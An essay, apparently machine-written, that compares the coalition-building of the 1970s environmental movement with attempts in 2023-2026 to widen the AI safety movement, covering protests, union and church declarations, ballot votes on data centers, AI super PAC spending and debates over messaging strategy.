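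The union's conservation department tried to repair the alliance. In May 1976 it brought more than 350 people from 140 organizations to Black Lake for a conference on "environmental and economic justice and jobs". They included steelworkers, welfare rights activists, and representatives of the Sierra Club and the Izaak Walton League. Lillian Benbow of Michigan's civil rights commission asked whether losing a job to an environmental rule was any different from losing it to racism.

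Many of those present supported a bill to cut adult unemployment to 3 percent, on the theory that workers who could easily find another job would have less to fear from an employer's threats. One group promoting this idea, Environmentalists for Full Employment, included Hazel Henderson, who had handed out leaflets about New York's dirty air in the 1960s.

Woodcock told the conference that pollution rules had closed few plants. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 75 closings since 1971 in which companies named pollution control as a significant factor. Those closings eliminated about 16,500 jobs. The agency had reason to prefer a low number, and the count leaves out layoffs at plants that stayed open. But the UAW alone had lost more than ten times as many jobs to the slump in car sales. If these figures are even roughly right, relaxing the exhaust limits could not have helped Detroit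 much.

In 1977 the union's leaders lobbied alongside General Motors for a fourth postponement. In *An Unhealthy Alliance Perhaps?*, Nader called their claims about jobs absurd. He pointed out that fuel economy had improved by 9 percent when Congress tightened the limit on nitrogen oxides by a third for 1977 models. The House of Representatives voted to delay the limits and to weaken two of the three permanently, and Nader gave the union much of the blame.

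Nader had the stronger technical argument, but he wrote nothing about unemployment in Detroit, which had frightened the union. A former labor official writes in Grist's *Labor and environmentalists have been teaming up since the first* (2010) that unions have "two hearts beating within a single breast", because their members breathe polluted air and also depend on the jobs that pollute it. In 1970, when work was plentiful, a union could risk asking for the end of the internal combustion engine. The environmentalists had no plan for keeping its support in a recession. The people at Black Lake did, but their plan depended on guaranteed jobs, which Congress never provided. By the mid-1980s, according to Rector, plant closures and the Reagan administration's attacks had put unions, civil rights groups and environmentalists on the defensive.

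### Members, donors and organizers

In his Forest History Society memoir, Michael McCloskey of the Sierra Club described the club during the membership boom of 1970 as a "well-established brand" in a "new market for environmentalism". He worked to keep the club's name in the press. To give the club a figurehead after David Brower left, he put a quotation from John Muir on its letterhead and had the staff celebrate Muir's birthday.

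This was a sensible way to recruit strangers, but it brought in a different kind of member. Under the old sponsorship rule, every new member already knew someone in the club. A person who joined in 1971 after reading about the club in a magazine could pay dues for years without meeting another member.

*Behavioral Commitment to Environmental Protection* (Manzo and Weinstein, 1987) compared 47 active members of the Sierra Club with 46 inactive ones. The two groups differed in their friendships within the club, in how much they believed citizens could change things, and in whether an environmental problem had harmed them personally. Active members may have made their friends by being active, so we can't conclude that friendship came first. But the finding about friendship fits the early success of the Izaak Walton League, whose chapters offered a social life as well as a cause.

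Earth Day left behind tens of thousands of people who had planned an event themselves, and many of them stayed active for years. Adam Rome compares them to owners of small businesses rather than of franchises. He thinks the movement has suffered from neglecting this kind of local organizing. In *As Earth Day turns 50, its origins provide lessons for today's climate* (Hsu, 2020), an article from his university, he says that environmental and climate groups now largely lack this local reach, and that change "can't come from within the DC Beltway alone". A national group can easily end up in this position if it needs its members mainly for their money, because it then has little reason to spend any of that money on teaching them to organize.

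Defenders of the national groups can reply that lawyers and lobbyists won the cases. A lawsuit stopped the Alaska pipeline in 1970, which no crowd could have done, and another pushed the government to act on DDT. Doug Scott, who had run the Michigan teach-in, became a professional lobbyist for the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club. He considers a 1980 law protecting land in Alaska one of his main achievements. The law more than doubled the size of the national park system.

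Scott's career also supports Rome's argument, because he learned to organize by filling a basketball arena. The lawyers depended on laws that Congress had passed when the public was paying attention. Professional staff were very good at using and defending those laws, but they were less well placed to win new ones against serious opposition, because a senator can't tell from a legal brief how many voters care about the issue.

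### How the parties divided

In an August 1991 *Wall Street Journal* poll, eight in ten Americans called themselves environmentalists, and half of those called themselves strong ones, according to The American Prospect's *Great Environmental Awakening* (1992). Most people in a Harris poll from about the same time rated a clean environment above a satisfactory sex life. These answers didn't commit anyone to anything, but if 80 percent of the country accepted the label, a great many Republicans must have been among them.

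Environmentalism has much less bipartisan support now. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Heninger (2024) calls the issue "extremely partisan" and summarizes "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?", a longer report he wrote for the research group AI Impacts. He argues that the split was not inevitable and that particular people's choices caused it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, environmentalists and climate scientists formed alliances with Democrats, above all Al Gore, and made no similar effort with Republicans who might have listened.

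In Heninger's account, two defeats then made matters worse. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, with exemptions for favored industries. In 1997 it backed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected. These proposals gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. Heninger blames the companies more than the environmentalists, but thinks the environmentalists could have made this harder for them. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* reports that as late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change.

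The movement's shift in focus may also have contributed. Its early campaigns were mostly about local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, on which the parties often had no fixed position. From the late 1980s it turned increasingly to climate change, a global problem. A Republican mayor could support cleaning up a river without asking what the national party thought, but a treaty on greenhouse gases left less room for such independence.

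Heninger cites as evidence parts of Europe and East Asia, where the issue is less partisan. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* argues that the United States is unusual in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. The reviewer accepts that Gore and Clinton may deserve some blame, but finds little evidence about what environmentalists did or what would have happened if they had acted differently. The reviewer also suggests another explanation, that a clash with the fossil fuel companies was inevitable once the government proposed policies that would seriously cut their profits.

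Research from the 1970s supports a position between the two. Van Liere and Dunlap reported that party made little difference to ordinary voters' concern about the environment, but that Democrats in legislatures were already significantly more supportive of protecting it than Republicans. In 1975 Dunlap had given reasons to expect this: environmental laws cost businesses money and enlarged the government, and Republicans tended to dislike both. Politicians were therefore divided well before Gore's alliances, and it would have taken effort to keep the division from spreading to voters. The Sierra Club Bulletin had warned environmentalists in January 1971 against becoming "too closely allied with one party".

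The partisan split did not clearly help the movement. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that as the split widened, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major laws, and presidents kept reversing each other's policies.

In April 2026 Rome told Curwood that the lessons of Earth Day were harder to list than they had once been. He said many people in 1970 had looked to the government to solve environmental problems, which a large part of the country can no longer accept. Nelson had trusted in serious public conversation, which Rome now finds hard to imagine. When Rome asked his students what they expected of Earth Day that year, they said pretty much nothing. They were more hopeful about community gardens, where people who disagree about politics might at least talk to one another.

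## AI safety's attempts to widen its base, 2023 to December 2026

AI safety stayed small partly because many of its early supporters thought publicity was dangerous, whereas the conservation clubs of the 1950s stayed small partly because they rarely tried to recruit. The AI safety supporters feared that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would prompt companies to race to build it. Transformer concedes that they had a point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller that warned of the danger, but it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies.

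### The inside game

People who worried about AI therefore tended to take jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks, and argue for caution from there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, describes this "inside game" and its results. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included transparency rules for AI. Britain hired researchers from leading AI companies to test models at its AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing requirements that safety advocates had championed. Then President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. AI safety lacked the voter backing that the conservation clubs had. The Rockefellers had once given conservationists similar access to Washington, but the clubs could also produce thousands of letters from voters when an official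 ignored them.

The field's ties to effective altruism made it harder to find allies. The two shared donors, conferences and many of their best-known people, so outsiders could hardly tell them apart. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as only a step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Insularity was also one of the main complaints about the field in a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in about 2024. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

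### PauseAI and the first street protests

PauseAI, which started in 2023 and wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, was one of the first groups to hold street protests on the issue. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI, read the article and went on to run organizations that warn the public about it. The argument could evidently persuade someone outside the field, but few others followed Sherman.

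PauseAI had no equivalent of the Sierra Club's sponsorship rule. Felix de Simone, an organizer with its US branch, says it welcomes people worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Even so, its protests were often tiny. Holly Elmore, the director of the US branch, said in 2024 that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". That may be true of researchers, but it doesn't explain why other people stayed away. Most of them had probably never heard of PauseAI's demand for a pause.

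Michaël Trazzi had been to one of these small protests and found it frustrating. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and in March 2026 he organized the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. The marchers gathered outside the office of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety. They wanted chief executives to commit to pausing development if every other company did the same. The demand is sensible, since no company wants to stop alone, but it is hard to fit on a banner, and one sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH" instead.

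Three weeks later, on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. It forbids its members to break the law, but anyone can post in its forum, so it can't choose who will be linked with it.

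### Unions and churches sign a declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, has the most varied list of supporters so far. About 40 organizations signed it, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed. Other signatories include PauseAI, the long-standing AI safety group Future of Life Institute, and two organizations founded by Ralph Nader, who spoke on the eve of the first Earth Day.

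Very few of these signatories come from AI safety's original base. A teachers' union worries about classrooms and an actors' union about its members' faces and voices, so neither needs to believe in superintelligence to want humans in charge. But an organization can sign a statement without asking its members to do anything. The auto workers' union did more than that in 1970, when it printed a newsletter and paid the postage.

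The Future of Life Institute also helped start a second alliance with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, including the Atlantic Council and an AI governance group at Oxford. Its work includes coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems and testing campaign messages. This work is useful, but the coalition mostly adds experts and donors to a field that already had plenty of both.

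### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings became much louder in early September 2026. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, who had met Yudkowsky in Berkeley that February, announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

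Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page, collects the statements that followed. Evan Hubinger, who was still working on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone "and we need to slow down". By 14 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's head, Altman, had warned that humanity could lose control of its future to AI.

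Campaigners had very good witnesses, but only about two dozen people came when Stop the AI Race rallied on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout. But the Santa Barbara oil spill had brought out thousands of local residents within weeks. They could see the oil on their own beach, while people who heard about Coxon's resignation had only Coxon's word for the danger.

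### Irreplaceable and its plan

Irreplaceable, the group behind the campaign page, comes from outside AI safety. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded it that August. It aims to turn "anxiety and anger about AI" into federal law.

Irreplaceable puts familiar harms first. Its home page tells visitors that AI is coming for their jobs, making their children less safe and raising their electricity bills. It then says that technology executives openly admit to building "a doomsday machine". The group has three demands, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. The say would give ordinary Americans control over how and where companies use AI, and the stake is an economy that benefits everyone. Existential risk comes under the slowdown, which would prevent the development of AI systems that endanger humans and the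 planet.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal for each year:

- 2026: build a base of "millions of people", starting from anger about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and children.
- 2027: form a coalition of unions, advocacy groups, parents, nurses and clergy, and agree on a federal agenda.
- 2028: press every candidate in the presidential election year to endorse the three demands.
- 2029: push the new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days.
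- 2030: have binding rules in force by 1 January.

The last two steps leave less than a year between the inauguration and the deadline. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act within a year, but it had been passing weaker air pollution laws since 1963. The plan also assumes the group can build a mass base in its first few months. So far it has found allies more easily. Its page for the October walkout first listed 18 partner organizations and later 22, so the group was well into the work planned for 2027 before it had much of a base.

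The partners included National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), the Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. Stop the AI Race was one of the few that had come out of AI safety. Nearly all the partners with a political leaning were on the left, including one called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the federal immigration agency. The religious and conservative groups that had signed the declaration in March were not partners.

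### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable's organizers used the 20 October walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. They compared it with the nuclear weapons freeze campaign, which drew a million people to Central Park in June 1982. They chose a Tuesday, when students had classes to walk out of. The later version of the walkout page invited anyone to host an event, much as Gaylord Nelson had let local people organize Earth Day.

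KQED reports that activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs that included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". One organizer from Irreplaceable and one from Stop the AI Race spoke, so the newcomers and the older protest movement at least shared a platform.

Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics and computer science, feared that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs new graduates usually get. Another senior complained that people could no longer write a basic essay. Two days before the walkout, organizers in Boston expected students from seven universities, including Harvard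 and MIT, to gather at the State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored that rally.

Nobody seems to have published a national headcount. If each of the 50 sites drew 25 to 100 people, the total would be 1,250 to 5,000, and a few large rallies could push it higher. In 1961 Women Strike for Peace brought out about 50,000 women in sixty cities. The October events already had a respectable number of sites, but their crowds were small by comparison.

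### Two protests in November

A smaller campaign, about AI in schools, drew about 50 people to Google's New York offices on 11 November, twice as many as the walkout had drawn to OpenAI's office. They demanded a moratorium on AI in the city's schools and were angry that Google had decided to disable its search engine for schools that switched off its AI features. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reports that the groups present included librarians, education workers and opponents of screens in classrooms. Similar rallies took place that day in Chicago, Boulder, Durham and elsewhere. A parent can understand this complaint without any theory of superintelligence, though 50 people is a small crowd for New York.

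Three days later Stop the AI Race returned to the AI safety movement's original concern. The marchers wanted President Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in China, to agree to end the AI arms race. Organizers announced marches for 14 November in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* gave the Paris route as running from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In Greece, Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) covered the protest outside OpenAI and ran the slogan that nobody wins a race to the cliff. No reliable turnout figure exists for the day.

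| Date in 2026 | Protest | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Companies to pause if all others do | A few dozen to a couple hundred |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | An end to the AI race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable's national walkout | A freeze on AI development | 50 cities and campuses; about two dozen in San Francisco |
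| 11 November | Schools coalition, New York | No AI in schools for now | About 50 |
| 14 November | Marches in four cities | A deal between the United States and China | No reliable figure |

### Data centers on the ballot

Far more people acted against AI at the polls on 3 November than at all of these protests combined. Data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models, use a great deal of electricity and often water. Voters across the country sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio alone held 21 of these votes. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a billion-dollar data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its city charter.

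Voters opposed data centers mainly for local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and points out that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years. Mayor Hatcher had called the environment a distraction in 1970, but Black organizers were among the first to oppose data centers.

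The campaigners in Ohio had their own organization, Conserve Ohio, which has supporters in both parties. It backed charter amendments against very large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several got more than 70 percent of the vote, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium on new data centers, defeated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, and Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a pause, won in Georgia. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Ruddock is more cautious, because voters were also thinking about prices and the Trump administration's conduct. As in 1972, the ballot measures are much better evidence than the candidate races.

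### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

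The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

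Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, roughly 300 times what the whole Dirty Dozen campaign cost in 1970, before adjusting for inflation. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the issue.

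After that race the networks became more careful. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Of these races, they spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

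The industry's opponents also lost some races. In Florida, Public First spent more than $850,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than the networks' efforts.

Press totals can also mislead. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count covers the cryptocurrency industry as well as AI. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White puts cryptocurrency's share of the $250 million at $170 million. She also warns that super PACs improve their records by backing candidates who are certain to win. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so a long list of victories would be weak evidence of its influence.

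Public First gave AI safety its first serious presence in elections, but a handful of large donors paid for it, several of them from the industry that the field wants to regulate. It was a better-funded version of insider politics and did not require any new supporters.

### Public opinion and the place of extinction

Americans had turned against AI well before the election. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, more voters had a negative view of AI than a positive one, and the gap was wider than it was for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In Britain, 72 percent of respondents told the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

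In NBC's November exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center proposed in their own community, and 56 percent called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second figure probably overstates how much the issue mattered to voters, because the pollsters named the subject themselves, as pollsters had in the 1960s questions about local pollution. The question also combined AI with data centers, so we can't tell how many of these voters were thinking about their electric bills.

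In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer reports that job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, while men fill most of the field's technical jobs. AI safety's original supporters therefore differ from the worried public in who they are and what they fear most.

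People can rank extinction last and still take the danger seriously. A mother can put her job first and still think that companies should not build something that might kill everyone. Extinction may also have moved up since the poll, which was taken before the heads of two leading companies warned in September 2026 about where AI was going. But in that November's campaigns, voters heard much more about water and power than about superintelligence.

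### Which measures have moved

Membership has changed least. Irreplaceable asks visitors to add their names, receive text messages and donate, which builds a mailing list like the one in Denis Hayes's office. No AI safety group yet appears to have a large dues-paying membership, or local chapters like those that made the Izaak Walton League grow so fast. The organizations that signed the declaration have members, but most joined because of their jobs, faith or politics.

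Participation has spread to more places without yet drawing large crowds. Fifty sites in one day was an advance on a single protest in San Francisco, but even a generous estimate of the walkout's turnout is a tiny fraction of Earth Day's. The ballot measures drew far more people. It is unclear whether a vote against a data center counts as support for AI safety, since many of those voters would probably say they were voting about their town.

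Public opinion has moved furthest toward regulation, but AI safety groups can't take much of the credit. Much of the anger is about jobs, household bills and children, and people can form opinions about those without hearing from groups like PauseAI.

The range of issues has widened the most, at least on paper. In 2023 PauseAI asked for a halt to the most powerful systems. By October 2026 a single campaign covered layoffs, privacy, electricity, water and human extinction. Casar, the congressman who sponsored the superintelligence bill with Sanders, called the revolt against data centers an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake", so at least one politician connects the two causes.

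Most of the campaigners may not see themselves as part of one movement. In 2025, Transformer found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence. People in the 1960s had likewise seen themselves as members of freeway groups or bird groups, until a shared day and name gave them a reason to meet. The October walkout was an attempt at such a day, but Conserve Ohio was not among its listed partners.

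## What AI safety could borrow, and the case against borrowing it

Ten days after the 2026 election, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) urged the country's leaders to "take the reins". Schlosberg and Jones write for Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that had been fighting data centers as a threat to local communities. Some AI safety organizers hope that many people will make the same shift, from opposing a nearby data center to wanting limits on the AI that companies develop there.

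Earth Day's organizers encouraged journeys like this in several ways. They led with harm people already felt, let local hosts run the events, and found sponsors and speakers outside the conservation clubs. They also taught before they made demands, reached schools and parents as well as campuses, and followed up at the polls. AI safety organizers could try all of these, but some people who warn against doing so are just as concerned about the danger of AI.

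### Leading with harm people already feel

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First doubts that talk of extinction will bring hundreds of people to a protest. He told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these issues "symptoms" and thinks the underlying problem is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. Brookings likewise treats the backlash against data centers as a fight over who will control AI.

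McCoy also argues that AI safety needs allies who bring voters, because the industry will always have more money and influence than the field has alone. He thinks Congress will pass some law on AI sooner or later, and he expects the groups that have organized by then to shape it.

John Sherman, the video producer who now campaigns on AI risk, worries mainly about extinction but says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He describes a family in Ohio whose members each have a different reason to come to the same meeting. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction. A company is also building a data center behind the local school.

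In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that warnings about losing control of AI have never caught on as a political platform, so a popular movement would have to draw on fears about work, inequality and the environment. Those causes already have more supporters and clearer demands, so he expects them to take over the movement that AI safety funders had paid to start.

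The takeover would matter most when legislators wrote the details of a law. Leicht predicted in *Press Play To Continue*, in the spring of 2026, that safety advocates would be among the weakest parties in those negotiations. Their allies would trade away provisions that only they cared about, such as limits on what companies develop for internal use.

Other movements do have plans for the opponents of data centers. In April, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomed them as the working-class coalition that many on the left had "always dreamed of". On 5 December, an international team of organizers announced a day of action against data centers in Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026). Its summary mentions climate emissions, mass surveillance and military uses of AI. Even Schlosberg and Jones, who want brakes on advanced AI, introduce it as a danger to the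 economy, democracy and the planet.

Some allies dislike talk of extinction. The journalist Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and work, said that Senator Sanders's remarks about it were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Many on the left think the companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, while safety advocates are frightened because they believe the companies' claims.

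Transformer replies to Leicht that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to get into a bill at all. This is a good argument for having allies. But McCoy and Sherman also predict that the allies will come to support limits on dangerous systems, and nobody seems to have tested that prediction. We would learn more about it from surveying data center opponents twice, a year apart, than from either side's reasoning.

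### Handing events to local hosts

Nelson let every town decide what its Earth Day was about. AI safety groups could do the same by sending out kits that libraries, churches and union halls could use to hold public meetings.

Planning commission meetings in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 people, usually drew about three people. In September 2025, hundreds came to oppose a billion-dollar data center. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting went on past two in the morning. One organizer said the opponents ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers, and added, "It's not political." The township paused data center development for six months, and the developer withdrew. By 2026, more than 100 towns and cities had passed moratoriums or bans, according to Mitbestimmung, a German magazine on labor relations.

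The main objection is that hosts choose their own subject. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell brought up water, a worry that Understanding AI considers greatly exaggerated. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. In February 2026, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a London march that PauseAI had organized with a left-leaning group. He came away feeling that he had supported a general protest against big technology companies.

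In 1970 this freedom did little harm, because a town that cleaned up its own river helped the cause whatever its reasons. But when a town turns away a data center, the developer may just build it elsewhere. The developer that withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. Local hosts could get far more people talking about AI, but their local victories would not add up the way river cleanups did.

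### Sponsors and messengers from outside

The auto workers' union gave the first Earth Day money, postage and a reputation that the conservation clubs lacked. Sherman wants AI safety to find similar help from ordinary people speaking in their own communities, "not strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an eight-week program for video makers, thinks the danger is easy enough to explain to his parents, but he says experts treat explaining it as a nuisance.

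Leicht objects that politicians will think someone has bought the messengers. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposal to stop states from passing AI laws. He believes they rejected it because the public anger looked genuine. If safety donors had organized the callers beforehand, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed them as a front. Senior Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went.

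He also fears for the field's reputation with experts, which he considers one of its two main assets, along with the public's unprompted support for regulation. Sherman's own career is an example of the risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

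Radicals can help moderates too. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactics, but the protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people can tell the radicals from the moderates. In AI safety, the same donors often support both, which makes them harder to tell apart.

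He suggests relying on narrow groups that really represent somebody. He praises Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, and suggests similar groups for artists and workers. This is closer to 1970 than he may realize, since the auto workers spoke for auto workers then and didn't have to become a wilderness club.

Sponsors can best answer the charge of fakery by paying their own way, as that union did with its members' dues. Such sponsors can also support the narrower cause. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

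### Teaching before demanding

A teach-in on AI could put critics of AI safety and people from the industry on the same stage. One of Leicht's objections to a mass movement is a good argument for holding such debates.

He points out that members commit to particular demands and see any change as a betrayal. Yet AI is developing so fast that sensible demands go out of date. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand today, as would one built around a fixed limit on the computation used to train a model. People who have been to a debate have not committed to any such demand, so they can change their minds as the technology changes.

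Teaching can also fail. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay, a climate campaigner recalls that the movement spent years making better graphs and writing scripts for answering deniers, expecting people to act once they had the facts. It also relied heavily on fear, which left many people feeling helpless. People came to care because of things closer to home, such as the hot summer that cut days off the school year of the campaigner's daughter in the Netherlands.

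Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which asked governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop training of large models. The essay grants his logic but calls the article lousy communication, because it hardly explained to newcomers why AI could be worse than a nuclear war.

These are good arguments against lecturing people, but they apply less to the teach-ins of 1970, where tens of thousands of people had to work out what they thought and say it in public. The real drawback is that a debate doesn't produce a demand a senator can vote on, so somebody still has to turn the interest into one afterwards.

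### Schools and parents

About half of Earth Day's participants came from schools. A lesson on AI would be easy to arrange because teachers already have to deal with chatbots and homework. Parents are probably more important. At a United Nations meeting on AI in 2026, the climate campaigner noticed that the loudest applause went to an appeal about children rather than one about biological weapons.

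A parent may not need Sherman's indirect routes to worry about extinction. Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley, came to the San Francisco protest in March straight from his son's sixth birthday party. He spoke about extinction, and teared up as he said he didn't know whether the boy would survive. Understanding AI called it perhaps the day's most powerful speech.

Teaching AI safety in class could terrify children who can do nothing about the danger, so a principal who would approve a litter pick-up would have good reason to refuse. A school could teach pupils how AI systems work and go wrong, and discuss the risk of extinction at a parents' evening instead. But the evidence that Earth Day changed children's opinions comes from surveys taken seven or more years later, and there may not be that much time to make AI safe.

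### Following up at elections

Candidates took up AI in 2026 without much help from the safety movement. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertising about the technology industry in 136 races for Congress and governor, while Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning big technology companies from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 advertisements usually focused on the cost of living and corruption, though a few candidates warned of AI's dangers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Ohio as another state where Democrats took the governorship after campaigning against data centers.

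Leicht had said in August that he wouldn't be surprised if the midterms were "still fairly quiet" about AI. He underestimated how soon politicians would take it up, but was more accurate about which AI issues they would raise.

We can't tell from Newsweek's figures whether the midterms were a second Dirty Dozen. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated the voting records and statements of 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it appeared as favorable to AI. But it gives no such figure for the Republicans who kept their seats. If most of them were favorable too, the 13 defeats would be evidence only of a bad year for Republicans.

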